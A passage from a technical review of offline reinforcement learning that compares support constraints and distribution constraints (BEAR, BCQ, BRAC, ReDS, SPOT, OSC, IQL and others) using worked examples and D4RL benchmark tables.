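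Even the limit of 100 is of little practical use. With γ = 0.99, the first theorem multiplies C(Π) · D by 9,900. If C(Π) were 1, its lowest possible value, and each round of training added an error of only 0.01, the theorem would allow a shortfall of 99. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. The theorems give a reason to restrict the support, but they hardly predict how well the resulting policy will perform. They also give little help in choosing ε, because it affects the bounds almost entirely through f(ε), which nobody can measure for a robot with continuous states.

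The case for a support constraint over a distribution constraint depends on D. If the Q-function is about equally accurate for all supported actions, a policy can concentrate on any of them without incurring more error, so it need not match β's probabilities. Kumar and colleagues expect large neural networks to have this even accuracy because they can fit rare examples as well as common ones. But Fujimoto and colleagues warned that networks may fit rare actions poorly. Noise in the outcomes also makes estimates for rare actions less accurate, however flexible the network is. An average over 10 records has a typical error ten times as large as an average over 1,000. Kumar and colleagues tried giving rare actions more weight when training BEAR, which should improve the fit, but it brought little benefit.

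### How BEAR uses a few samples

Since searching the set Π_ε directly is impractical, BEAR trains a policy network to maximise the estimated value while keeping an average distance from the data below 0.05. Kumar and colleagues also call this limit ε, but it is unrelated to the threshold on β. A multiplier on the distance rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is well within it. For the backup, BEAR draws several actions from the policy and uses the one with the highest score, which is a weighted combination of several Q-networks' estimates, as in BCQ. It chooses actions in a similar way when running the policy.

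The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It requires a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. BEAR mostly uses exp(−|x − y|/σ), known as the Laplacian kernel, with a width σ of 10 or 20. If x and x′ are independent actions from π, and y and y′ are independent actions from β, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)].

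The first and last terms measure how similar each policy's actions are to one another, and the middle term measures how similar one policy's actions are to the other's. For the kernels BEAR uses, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore compares whole distributions, which makes it a surprising choice for a support constraint. Its practical advantage is that it can be estimated from samples alone, without knowing the probabilities.

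Kumar and colleagues argue that an estimate from only a few samples behaves differently. Suppose P is a distribution over actions, and Q is spread evenly over 16 actions drawn from P. Four draws from Q have a 67% chance of all being different, and if they are, they look just like four draws from P. A small sample reveals little about how probability is distributed within the support, but it can reveal actions far outside it. In simulations with up to about ten samples, the estimated MMD was slightly higher between a normal distribution and itself than between that distribution and a uniform one covering its central part.

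The formula explains this result. The estimator compares each sampled action with every action in its own sample, including itself, where the similarity is always 1. With n actions from each policy, its expected value is

MMD² + (1/n) · (1 − E[k(x, x′)]) + (1/n) · (1 − E[k(y, y′)]).

The second term gets smaller as π's own actions become more alike, so a small n favours somewhat narrower policies. The next table shows the size of this effect when β is a standard normal distribution and the Laplacian kernel is much wider than the spread of the actions. All values are multiplied by σ.

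| Learned policy | Full MMD² | Expected estimate from four samples |
|---|---|---|
| Copies β | 0 | 0.56 |
| Uniform between −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Always 0 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Always 1 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Always 3 | 4.87 | 5.16 |

With four samples, the MMD estimate is slightly lower for the uniform policy than for an exact copy of β. But it still rises steadily as a policy moves away from the centre of the data. Always choosing 1, an action well inside the data, gives an estimate nearly three times as high as copying β. A true support constraint would treat the first four policies alike and reject only the last. The few-sample MMD penalises deterministic policies less than KL does, since KL is infinite for them here, but it is still a measure of distance. Kumar and colleagues describe a theoretically sound method of matching supports as an open question.

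### BEAR on random, medium and expert data

Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a four-legged robot. Each dataset held a million transitions from either a random policy, a partly trained one or a fully trained one. They repeated each experiment five times and compared BEAR with BCQ, imitation, a KL-penalised method and TD3, a standard method with no constraint.

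On medium data, BEAR beat both BCQ and TD3 by large margins, and the KL-penalised method usually did no better than imitation. On expert data, BEAR matched the expert and BCQ also did well, but TD3 failed. On random data, BCQ failed, while BEAR exceeded the average return in the data and TD3 often did well too. BEAR was the only method that learned from both expert and random data. However, its performance sometimes declined in long training runs, and a developer with only offline data has no simple way to tell when to stop training.

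Scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, show a similar pattern. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) lists results for three of these robots on a scale where 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The paper's own method, also called BRAC+, limits a KL divergence. The table averages the scores over the robots.

| Source of the data | Imitation | SAC, no constraint | BEAR | BRAC+ |
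|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.5 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Medium policy | 23.9 | −0.9 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Medium and expert policies together | 51.4 | 1.1 | 63.3 | 97.6 |
| All data from training up to a set level | 20.5 | 1.0 | 30.5 | 55.0 |

The constraint made little difference on random data, which fits the view that such data covers most actions. On medium data, the unconstrained method did no better than acting at random, while BEAR scored about twice as high as imitation.

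To test whether the type of constraint mattered, Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with a KL divergence in BEAR, changing nothing else. KL worked well in some cases, such as on expert data. On medium data, it did well on HalfCheetah, where it learned faster than MMD, but failed badly on Hopper and Walker2d. They had predicted that KL would do worse because it is too conservative. But an overly conservative constraint should produce something like imitation, with modest returns and stable values. Instead, the estimated values often diverged, which suggests that the KL version was failing to keep the policy near the data. In a second comparison, they tuned the strength of the KL constraint by hand until training was stable, and MMD still did better on Hopper and Walker2d. That result is better evidence for their explanation, though it covers only two robots and one way of estimating β. MMD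 also worked slightly better with four samples than with ten, as their argument about small samples implies.

### Whether BCQ constrains the support

Kumar and colleagues describe BCQ as a method that keeps the learned distribution close to β, much as imitation does. Their evidence is that BCQ's returns often tracked those of imitation, and that it failed on random data. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the later method SPOT, instead classifies BCQ as an explicit support constraint and BEAR as only an implicit one, because BEAR relies on an observed property of MMD with few samples.

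The disagreement largely comes down to n. Suppose the generative model reproduces β exactly and Φ = 0. An action a is then among the n candidates with probability

1 − (1 − β(a))ⁿ,

which is never more than n · β(a). BCQ can't choose an action that isn't a candidate, so its density ratio is at most n. With ten candidates, it can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was in the data, which is a limit on the distribution. As n grows, that limit loosens until only the exact support constraint remains.

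In the eleven-action example, BCQ would choose the best common action about 65% of the time with n = 10 and about 99% of the time with n = 44. The overrated rare action, which β takes once in a million decisions, would be a candidate in about 0.004% of decisions at n = 44. With a million candidates, it would be a candidate in about 63% of decisions, and BCQ would choose it in those. Sampling n candidates therefore acts as a soft threshold on β(a) at around 1/n, and a moderate n gives most of the benefit of an ε-support constraint.

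Ten candidates are much less likely to include a good action when actions have many components. Suppose the data is random and a good action needs every component to be in the better half of its range. Ten candidates almost certainly include a good action if there is one component, but the chance falls to 94% with two components and 15% with six. This would explain why BCQ learned well from random data in Fujimoto and colleagues' two small tests, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, but failed on random data from larger robots. Kumar and colleagues had the same difficulty with a version of BEAR that sampled actions without training the policy to seek high values. It found poorer solutions, and they attribute this to the number of samples needed, which grows exponentially with the number of components.

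Neither label fits once Φ is above zero, since the perturbation can move a candidate to an action that the data never contained.

### When the recorded actions form two clusters

Zhang and colleagues object to MMD itself because, when the data comes from several policies, the recorded actions may form separate clusters, and MMD can assign a low penalty to actions that fall between these clusters. For example, if half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, the average of their actions would steer a car into the obstacle.

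In their example, 30% of the recorded actions lie around −2 and 70% around 2, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5. The learned policy is a narrow normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues report that MMD is lowest when the policy's mean is near 0, where there is almost no data. The formula for MMD gives a milder version of the problem when the Laplacian kernel is wide:

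| Mean of the learned policy | MMD² multiplied by σ | KL(π‖β), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2, in the larger cluster | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0, in the gap | 1.79 | 8.9 |
| −2, in the smaller cluster | 3.56 | 1.3 |

With these numbers, the larger cluster has the lowest MMD, so the constraint alone would not make the policy settle in the gap. But MMD penalises the gap only half as much as the smaller cluster, which holds almost a third of the recorded actions, so a moderate overestimate of the value of actions in the gap could draw the policy there. KL penalises the gap by far the most, because it depends on how likely the chosen actions are under β, regardless of how near they are to recorded actions.

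BEAR's design probably makes this worse. It estimates β with a model whose distribution has a single peak before BEAR limits the range of actions. A normal distribution fitted to the two clusters would peak at 0.8, which is also in the gap, so the samples BEAR uses to compute MMD would already include many actions that nobody took.

Zhang and colleagues compared MMD with KL on six D4RL datasets and found KL as good or better on all of them. The difference was small on four. KL did far better on the other two, which combined medium and expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and MMD failed to improve on imitation there. These two datasets are the most likely to contain two clusters, so the result supports the objection.

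It also conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' result on medium data for Walker2d, where MMD clearly outperformed KL. The two KL constraints differed in implementation as well as data. BRAC+ estimates β with a model that can represent several clusters, replaces the KL with an upper bound that can be estimated with less noise, and fixes the entropy of the learned policy. Its full version also penalises steep slopes in the Q-function, because Zhang and colleagues found that value estimates can diverge even when the policy stays close to β. They credit KL for BRAC+'s 63% advantage over BEAR on mixed data, but these other changes may account for part of it.

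## Divergence penalties and states that need different strengths

Most offline methods since BCQ and BEAR use a distribution constraint, usually a penalty on a divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. These methods do well on standard benchmarks, where support constraints have shown no general advantage. The best argument for support constraints is that some datasets, of a kind hardly found in those benchmarks, make any single penalty strength too strict in some states and too lax in others.

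### Where the penalty enters

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC (behaviour regularised actor critic) to compare such penalties. The actor, or policy network, always carries a penalty. In each state, it maximises

(average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from π) − α · D(π, β),

where D is the chosen divergence. BRAC can also put the penalty in the critic's target:

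target = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − α · D(π, β) in state s′], with a′ drawn from π.

A penalty in the actor alone covers only the policy's divergence from β in the current state. Adding the penalty to the target makes the Q-function include divergence in later states too. Suppose an action leads to a region where the policy stays 2 nats from β at every step. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty in the target lowers that action's value by 1.8, which discourages the policy from entering the region.

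Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and a later method, AWAC, apply a KL penalty without computing a divergence. They rely on the KL-penalised optimum given earlier, β(a) · exp(Q(a)/α)/Z. The recorded actions are already samples from β, so a method can approach this optimum by imitating them with suitable weights. In the form that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Train Once, Get a Family*, use for both methods, the policy maximises the average over recorded states and actions of

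exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α) · ln π(a|s).

Here V(s) is the value of the state, and Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action. A recorded action with an advantage of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of −1 when α = 1, and about 22,000 times as much when α = 0.2.

This approach needs no model of β, and it trains the policy only on recorded actions. The policy can still choose an action that nobody took. For example, if the good actions form two clusters, a policy with a single peak may place that peak between them.

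TD3+BC is simpler still. It takes TD3, a standard method with a deterministic policy π(s), and adds a term for behavioural cloning, which is another name for imitation. The policy maximises the average of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. The weight λ is a constant divided by the average size of the Q-values, so that the balance between the two terms does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

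The squared term has the same strength in every state. If the recorded actions in a state have mean m and variance v, the average penalty is (π(s) − m)² + v. The policy can't change v, so the penalty pulls it towards the mean equally hard whether the recorded actions agree closely or vary widely. KL divergence, however, depends on the spread. Between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, it is d²/(2σ²) nats. Moving the policy's mean 0.5 away from m therefore adds 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 0.125 nats when σ is 1, while the squared penalty rises by 0.25 in both cases.

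### Comparing the divergences

Wu and colleagues tested BRAC on the same four simulated robots as BEAR. For each robot, they partially trained a policy and recorded five datasets of a million transitions each. One dataset came from the policy alone. In each of the others, 40% of the transitions came from the policy, 40% from the policy with added noise, and 20% from random actions.

"Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared four penalties. MMD and one version of KL used a model fitted to the recorded actions in place of β, the policy that produced those actions. The other version of KL and the Wasserstein distance needed no model of β because they used a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the learned policy's actions from the recorded ones.

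None of the four divergences did consistently better or worse than the others, and all of them produced much better policies than the one that collected the data. Wu and colleagues also briefly tried two divergences designed to match supports and saw no clear benefit. They call the argument for support constraints "conceptually reasonable" but found no evidence for it in these experiments.

This conflicts with the comparison in which BEAR did worse with KL than with MMD. Tuning may explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues searched over six policy learning rates and five penalty strengths for each penalty and robot. They warn that reusing MMD's best settings for KL makes KL look worse than it is. Kumar and colleagues did tune the strength of the KL constraint in one of their comparisons, but the learning rate mattered too.

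The experiments also raise doubts about how BEAR works. BEAR increases its weight on MMD whenever the policy exceeds a set limit. With the recommended limit, the weight kept rising throughout training, so the policy was almost never within the limit and BEAR behaved more like a method with a large MMD penalty. A fixed weight did slightly better. Putting the penalty in the critic's target also helped slightly in most cases, though the results then depended a little more on the settings. BCQ did clearly worse than a KL penalty in the target.

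These results show what each penalty can achieve when well tuned. Wu and colleagues chose the settings by running the learned policies in the simulator, which a developer with only recorded data cannot do. They also checked whether the learned Q-values could be used to choose the settings, but found them a poor indicator of performance.

The policies they tested were also less tightly constrained than the penalties alone would make them. At each step of a test, they drew ten actions from the learned policy and used the one with the highest estimated value. As with BCQ's ten candidates, this can make an action up to ten times as likely as under the trained policy. So a policy that stays close to β in training can still concentrate on good actions when tested, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of constraint.

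Support constraints may also have had little chance to help with this data. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise in these robots' behaviour makes the states more varied, but not the actions within a state. They expect the distinction could matter more with fewer states or in single-decision problems. They also added noise at the same rate in every state, so the data was not designed to be much more varied in some parts than in others.

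### A well-tuned cloning penalty

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) studied how much better engineering could improve TD3+BC. Its method, ReBRAC, keeps the squared penalty in the actor and adds a second one to the critic's target, based on the difference between the policy's next action and the recorded next action. The two penalties have separate weights. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks and normalises the values passed between the critic's layers. On some tasks it uses larger batches or a higher discount factor.

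The table gives average D4RL scores, where 0 again corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, and in Adroit, a simulated hand manipulates objects. IQL estimates values using only recorded actions, CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that are more likely under the policy than in the data, and SAC-RND penalises actions unlike those in the data.

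| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | SAC-RND | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots (18 datasets) | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 60.9 | 76.8 |
| Adroit (12 datasets) | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 12.9 | 58.6 |

Tarasov and colleagues tuned ReBRAC, TD3+BC and IQL by the same procedure and then retrained each with ten new random seeds, so extra tuning alone does not explain ReBRAC's lead over the other two. The CQL scores come from other papers and could be lower under the same procedure.

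TD3+BC scored 0 on both datasets for the largest maze, while ReBRAC scored 60.4 and 54.4, although both methods penalise the squared distance from recorded actions. A weak result for one distribution constraint can therefore be due to its networks, discount factor or penalty weights, and is weak evidence about distribution constraints in general. Tarasov and colleagues found the higher discount factor vital in the mazes. The robot there receives a reward only at the goal, and a low factor may shrink that reward too much before it reaches the early states.

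The table contains no method with a support constraint, so it can't show that distribution constraints are better. But the table and BRAC's results together make it hard to argue that a policy must be free to ignore β's probabilities to do well. Any advantage of support constraints probably depends on the data.

### A line of states with one misleading stretch

The walk along a line discussed earlier comes from Kumar (2019), *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, which uses it as a small example of data on which distribution constraints fail. Between the start S and the goal G, the behaviour policy takes the wrong step with probability 0.9. The data there covers both steps well, so the Q-function can learn their values accurately. On the other side of S, however, the data lacks some of the actions.

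Under a tight penalty, the policy mostly repeats the wrong step. Suppose an attempt ends if the agent steps back from S. A policy that copies β then reaches a goal two steps away in 1.1% of attempts, and a goal five steps away in about one in 66,000. Kumar notes that the chance of reaching the goal tends to zero as the line gets longer.

With a loose penalty, the agent can learn to step towards the goal, but the backups beyond S can use actions that are missing from the data. If the network overestimates one of these actions, the error spreads back from state to state until it reaches S. The agent may then walk away from the goal because that direction appears more valuable.

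The states between S and G therefore need a weak penalty, and those beyond S need a strong one. An ordinary distribution constraint applies the same strength to all of them. A support constraint succeeds here because it permits both steps between S and G and forbids the missing actions beyond S.

### Two states and one penalty weight

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum allows us to work out how severe this conflict is. Consider two states:

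- In the **open state**, behaviour varies. The best action has β = 0.1 and is worth 1 more than any other action, and Q has learned this correctly.
- In the **narrow state**, everyone behaved alike. A network fitted to the data nevertheless gives a probability of 0.001 to an action that nobody took. This action is no better than the others, but Q overestimates it by 1.

The table shows the resulting probabilities for several penalty weights and for a support constraint that excludes every action with an estimated β of 0.01 or less.

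| Constraint | Best action in the open state | Unseen action in the narrow state |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, α = 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| KL penalty, α = 0.3 | 76% | 2.7% |
| KL penalty, α = 0.2 | 94% | 13% |
| KL penalty, α = 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| Support constraint, threshold 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

A weight of 0.1 is nearly ideal in the open state but works very badly in the narrow one. At this weight, the policy is 2.3 nats from β in the open state and 6.4 nats from the fitted model in the narrow state, even though it should stay closer in the narrow state.

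The harm depends on the true value of the unseen action. If it is as good as the others, choosing it does no direct harm, but at α = 0.1 the backup passes an overestimate of 0.96γ to earlier states. If its true value is instead 10 below the others and its estimated value is unchanged, the probabilities stay the same, because the policy is computed from the estimated values. The best single weight is then about a third, which loses about 0.5 in total over the two states compared with taking the best action in each, while the threshold loses nothing.

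The example depends on an imperfect estimate of β. If the penalty used the true probability of zero, a weak penalty would work in both states. Kumar's argument against loose penalties needs a similar premise. The premise usually holds in practice. For instance, a network fitted to continuous actions typically gives every action a positive density. The same numbers apply if β takes the action once in a thousand decisions but the dataset contains no example of it.

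A threshold also needs an estimate of β, and it can fail more abruptly than a KL penalty. If the fitted network gave the unseen action a probability of 0.02, the threshold would admit the action and the policy would always choose it, whereas a KL penalty with α = 1 would limit its probability to about 5%.

### Data in which behaviour varies unevenly

In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that real data often contains both kinds of state. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when they join a motorway, some merge quickly and safely while others hesitate or merge dangerously. Singh and colleagues call such data *heteroskedastic*, a statistical term for data whose spread varies. A good policy should follow the common behaviour at the light and choose the best behaviour when merging.

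Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms on a 24-by-16 grid. In the hallways, where a mistake means hitting a wall, the behaviour policy always heads for the goal. In the rooms, it has a bias of 0.8 towards moving away from the goal. AWR and CQL failed to reach the goal at any of the penalty strengths they tested. Strong penalties kept the agent wandering in the rooms, and weak ones let it run into the hallway walls. Their own method, ReDS, succeeded 80% of the time.

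To measure how unevenly a policy departs from the data, Singh and colleagues define its *differential concentrability*:

C_diff = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²]

Here s₁ and s₂ are drawn independently from the states the policy visits, D(s) is the policy's divergence from β in state s, and μ(s) is the frequency of that state in the data. Because the draws are independent, C_diff is twice the variance of √(D/μ). It is large if the policy stays close to β in some states and departs far from it in others, or if the states it visits differ greatly in how often they appear in the data.

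The theorem bounds how much a policy can improve on β while keeping the risk of doing worse below a chosen level. A larger C_diff requires a larger α to control the risk, which lowers the bound on the improvement even if the developer chooses the best possible α.

The theorem formalises the trade-off in the two-state table, but it doesn't directly measure how dangerous a policy is. A policy that departs equally far from β in equally common states has a C_diff of zero. In the informal version of the theorem, this policy meets the safety condition without any penalty, although it could clearly be dangerous if the departure is large.

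### How ReDS changes conservative Q-learning

ReDS (short for "reweighting distribution constraints to support") modifies conservative Q-learning, or CQL. CQL discourages unfamiliar actions by changing the Q-function. During training, it lowers the estimated values of actions that the current policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. If a table holds all the values, one round of training gives

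Q(s, a) = target − α · [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1].

An action loses value if the policy π takes it more often than β does, and gains value if π takes it less often. This acts as a distribution constraint because the policy is trained to maximise the adjusted values. The average deduction over the policy's actions equals α times the chi-squared divergence between π and β.

The difficulty is that CQL raises the values of all recorded actions, including bad ones. In a room where the data mostly leads away from the goal, this favours the wrong direction. ReDS therefore lowers values under a mixture that comes half from the policy and half from a second distribution, ρ, which concentrates on poor actions that are common in the data:

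ρ(a|s) is proportional to β(a|s) · exp(−A(s, a)/τ).

A is the advantage and τ controls how strongly ρ favours poor actions. ReDS trains ρ in the same way as AWR trains its policy, but with the sign of the advantage reversed. One round of training then gives

Q(s, a) = target − (α/2) · [π(a|s)/β(a|s) + ρ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 2].

Common but poor actions have a higher ρ/β than good ones, so they lose much of the increase that CQL would give them. An action with β = 0 still receives an infinite deduction if the policy takes it. Singh and colleagues call the result an approximate support constraint.

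The open state shows how closely ReDS approximates a support constraint. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the good action with probability 0.1 and a single bad action with probability 0.9, while the learned policy now takes the good action with probability 0.9 and ρ gives it probability 0.01. CQL then lowers the value of the good action by 8.9α relative to the bad one and ReDS lowers it by 3.9α, whereas an exact support constraint would not lower it at all.

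Most of the improvement in this example comes from the factor of a half in front of the policy's term. CQL with half its usual weight would have a relative deduction of 4.4α, not much more than that of ReDS. An experiment should therefore compare ReDS with CQL at a lower weight to show that the reweighting matters. The small maze experiment comes closest to this, since CQL failed there across a range of weights.

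### Results on uneven data

For larger tests, Singh and colleagues recorded new AntMaze data. In the "noisy" datasets, the behaviour is more random in some parts of the maze than in others. In the "biased" datasets, it favours particular routes in particular places. They also had a robot arm, guided only by camera images, pick up objects and either place them in a tray or sort them into bins. In the sorting data, the grasping was consistent, but the placing varied a great deal and objects often ended up in the wrong bin.

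To measure unevenness in practice, they trained a policy with CQL and calculated the standard deviation, across states, of its divergence from β. The table lists this standard deviation alongside the scores of CQL with and without ReDS.

| Task | Unevenness of the data | CQL | CQL with ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Large maze, noisy | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Medium maze, biased | 9 | 73 | 74 |
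| Large maze, biased | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Placing objects in a tray | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Sorting into bins, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Sorting into bins, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

As the argument predicts, ReDS helped in all four tasks with an unevenness of 18 or more and made little or no improvement in the other three. The original AntMaze datasets had an unevenness of only 2, which may be why distribution constraints do so well on them. ReDS also outperformed CQL overall on ten Atari games, with data from two or five policies that acted alike in some states and differently in others.

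The maze results average only three training runs, and Singh and colleagues chose the best version of each method's policy by testing in the simulator. They reused the settings from the corresponding D4RL tasks, so they did not retune CQL's penalty weight for the uneven data. ReDS also beat CQL by an average of about 4.5 points on six standard D4RL datasets for running and hopping robots. Singh and colleagues regard such data as fairly even, so some of the benefit may have another cause, such as the weaker penalty on the policy.

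The maze results do not favour support constraints in general either. BEAR and EDAC, which Singh and colleagues class as earlier support-constraint methods, scored 0 on all four maze datasets, whereas CQL and IQL scored between 39 and 73. How a method enforces its constraint evidently matters at least as much as the kind of constraint it is designed to impose.

### Letting the penalty vary between states

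The two-state example suggests another remedy, which is to vary the penalty's strength by state. With α = 0.1 in the open state and α = 1 in the narrow one, a KL-penalised policy takes the best action over 99.9% of the time and the unseen action 0.3% of the time, almost matching the threshold. A distribution constraint is then sufficient, provided that its strength is set correctly in each state.

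Wang and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the average KL, some set of limits for individual states allows a policy at least as good as the best one under the average limit. If we take that best policy and set each state's limit to the policy's KL there, the policy is still allowed, so the best policy under the new limits can't be worse. The proof shows that such limits exist but not how to find them from the data.

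Their method, FamO2O, trains one network to act under many penalty strengths and a second to choose, in each state, the strength that leads to the action with the highest estimated value. In the narrow state, that would be the weakest strength available, because it gives the overrated action the highest probability. Wang and colleagues recognise this risk and report that avoiding extremely weak penalties reduces it.

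FamO2O is also designed for policies that keep learning by acting after offline training, which gives them a chance to correct such errors. After this further training, it raised AWAC's average score over 15 D4RL datasets from 51.5 to 63.9, and IQL's from 76.5 to 83.4. These gains don't show how well it would choose penalties from recorded data alone.

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty's strength in each state by how likely the recorded actions are under the learned policy, rather than by Q. It raises the penalty if they are too unlikely and lowers it if they are likely enough. For TD3+BC, a recorded action is too unlikely if it is more than a threshold distance from the policy's action. This distance grows during training, so the constraint starts tight and then loosens.

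This rule would restrain the policy in the narrow state, where the unseen action is far from anything recorded. Used alone, it would also restrain the policy in the open state, because a policy that always takes the best action there differs from 90% of the recorded actions, and the rule would respond by strengthening the penalty. Luo and colleagues found that on low-quality data their rule pushed the policy towards poor actions. They therefore apply the penalty only to selected data, either the runs with the highest returns or the actions that a separately trained Q-function rates above average for their state. In the open state, this leaves mainly the good action to imitate.

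Over 12 datasets for running and hopping robots, the combined method raised the average score of TD3+BC from 83.4 to 93.1 and that of CQL from 85.9 to 94.9. In AntMaze, it raised TD3+BC's average from 22.0 to 46.0 and CQL's from 49.0 to 67.8. Luo and colleagues also found that adaptive strengths did better than a fixed strength on the selected data, so selection does not explain the whole gain. Selection still partly achieves what a support constraint is meant to achieve, because it lets the policy ignore common but poor actions.

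Even an ideal strength for each state has a limit, because a single state can contain both problems. Suppose a state has three actions:

| Action | Estimated β | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unseen | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |

The KL-penalised policy takes the good action at most about 62.5% of the time, at a penalty weight of α = 0.29, where it takes the unseen action 18.7% of the time. A stronger penalty moves probability to the common action, and a weaker one to the unseen action. A threshold of 0.01 removes the unseen action, so the policy can take the good action every time.

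The earlier version of the penalty, which drops the entropy term and chooses the action with the highest Q(a) + λ ln β(a), also selects the good action here for any λ between about 0.22 and 0.45. But once the estimated value of the unseen action exceeds about 3.1, no λ works. The support constraint's threshold works however large the error in that estimate is, provided that the good action is common enough to pass it.

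## Estimating which actions the data supports

A threshold on the behaviour policy β excludes any action that falls below it, however overestimated the action's value is, but only if the developer can tell which actions pass. β is usually unknown, and counting can't estimate it when actions are continuous, because a robot, for example, almost never takes exactly the same action twice. A fitted model can assign a density to any action, but the developer then has to choose the threshold ε, and the density depends on how widely the behaviour varies as well as how common the action is.

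Suppose an action has six components, and each follows a normal distribution in the data. The density at the centre is about 4,000 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 0.26 if it is 0.5. A density threshold of ε = 1 would admit about 99% of the recorded actions in the first case but reject even the most typical action in the second.

Some methods avoid a fixed threshold by penalising low-density actions, and others learn only from the recorded actions. Still others draw candidate actions from a generative model or search near the recorded ones.

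### Penalising actions with low density

SPOT, the method from *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, works as follows:

1. It fits a conditional variational autoencoder, the kind of model BCQ uses to generate actions, but uses it to estimate densities. The model gives a lower bound on ln β(a|s).
2. It trains a Q-network as TD3 does, with the policy's own action in the target.
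3. It trains a deterministic policy π(s) to maximise the average of Q(s, π(s)) + λ ln β(π(s)|s), after dividing the Q-values by their average size.

SPOT turns the limit on average density described earlier into a penalty with weight λ, so the developer has to choose λ instead of the threshold ε. In the experiments, SPOT's developers chose λ from at most six values by running the policies in the simulator, and they list this as a limitation.

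SPOT's penalty is the KL penalty without its entropy term, so it still favours actions with higher density inside the support. If one action has ten times the density of another, SPOT chooses the rarer one only if its value is more than 2.3λ higher.

When β is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the penalty is λ(π(s) − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. This is the squared distance used in TD3+BC, but weaker in states where the behaviour varies more, as the two-state example requires. SPOT still pulls the policy towards common actions in every state.

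Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show this failing in a grid where an agent can step only right or down and a single path leads to the goal. The behaviour policy takes the correct step less often the closer it gets to the goal, and a BRAC policy trained on this data did the same. SPOT chose the correct step where it was fairly common in the data, but chose the wrong one nearer the goal, where the correct step was rarer.

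The switch occurs when the difference in penalty exceeds the difference in value. Suppose the correct step is worth 1, the wrong step is worth 0 and λ is 0.5. If β takes the correct step 30% of the time, the difference in penalty is 0.5 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42, so the correct step scores higher. If β takes it 10% of the time, the difference is 0.5 × ln 9 = 1.10, so the wrong step scores higher.

Gao and colleagues' method, OSC (only support constraint), applies a fixed penalty λ to any action with an estimated density below ε and no penalty to the rest. Because this sudden step gives no useful gradient, OSC approximates it with a steep S-shaped curve. It estimates density with a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic actions by removing it in stages.

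The flat penalty is about λ both for an action just below the threshold and for one a billion times rarer, so an overestimate larger than λ still outweighs it. It also has almost no gradient far from the threshold, so it does little to pull back a policy that has strayed a long way. SPOT's penalty, by contrast, keeps growing as the density falls.

Gao and colleagues tested the two penalties with the same diffusion model, and OSC's did better on all nine datasets for running and hopping robots. But OSC did poorly on many of these datasets when it used SPOT's density model. The researchers explain that a small error near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off.

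On medium data for Walker2d, OSC performed worse when the threshold ε was too strict or too lenient, while the penalty weight and the steepness of the curve hardly mattered once they were large enough. OSC uses the diffusion model's denoising error as a stand-in for −ln β, so ε limits that error and can't be read directly as a probability.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps unrecorded actions out of the backup altogether. It trains a second network, V(s), on the Q-values of recorded actions, with an uneven squared error:

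loss = τ · (Q − V)² if Q is above V, and (1 − τ) · (Q − V)² if it is below.

The value of V that minimises the average loss is called the *τ-expectile*. With τ = 0.5 it is the mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions. IQL then uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. Keeping V separate matters when outcomes are random, because taking an expectile directly over the targets would overvalue actions that led to good next states by luck.

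If a fraction p of the recorded actions in a state have value 1 and the rest have value 0, the τ-expectile of their values is τp/(τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)).

| τ | Good actions are 50% of the data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
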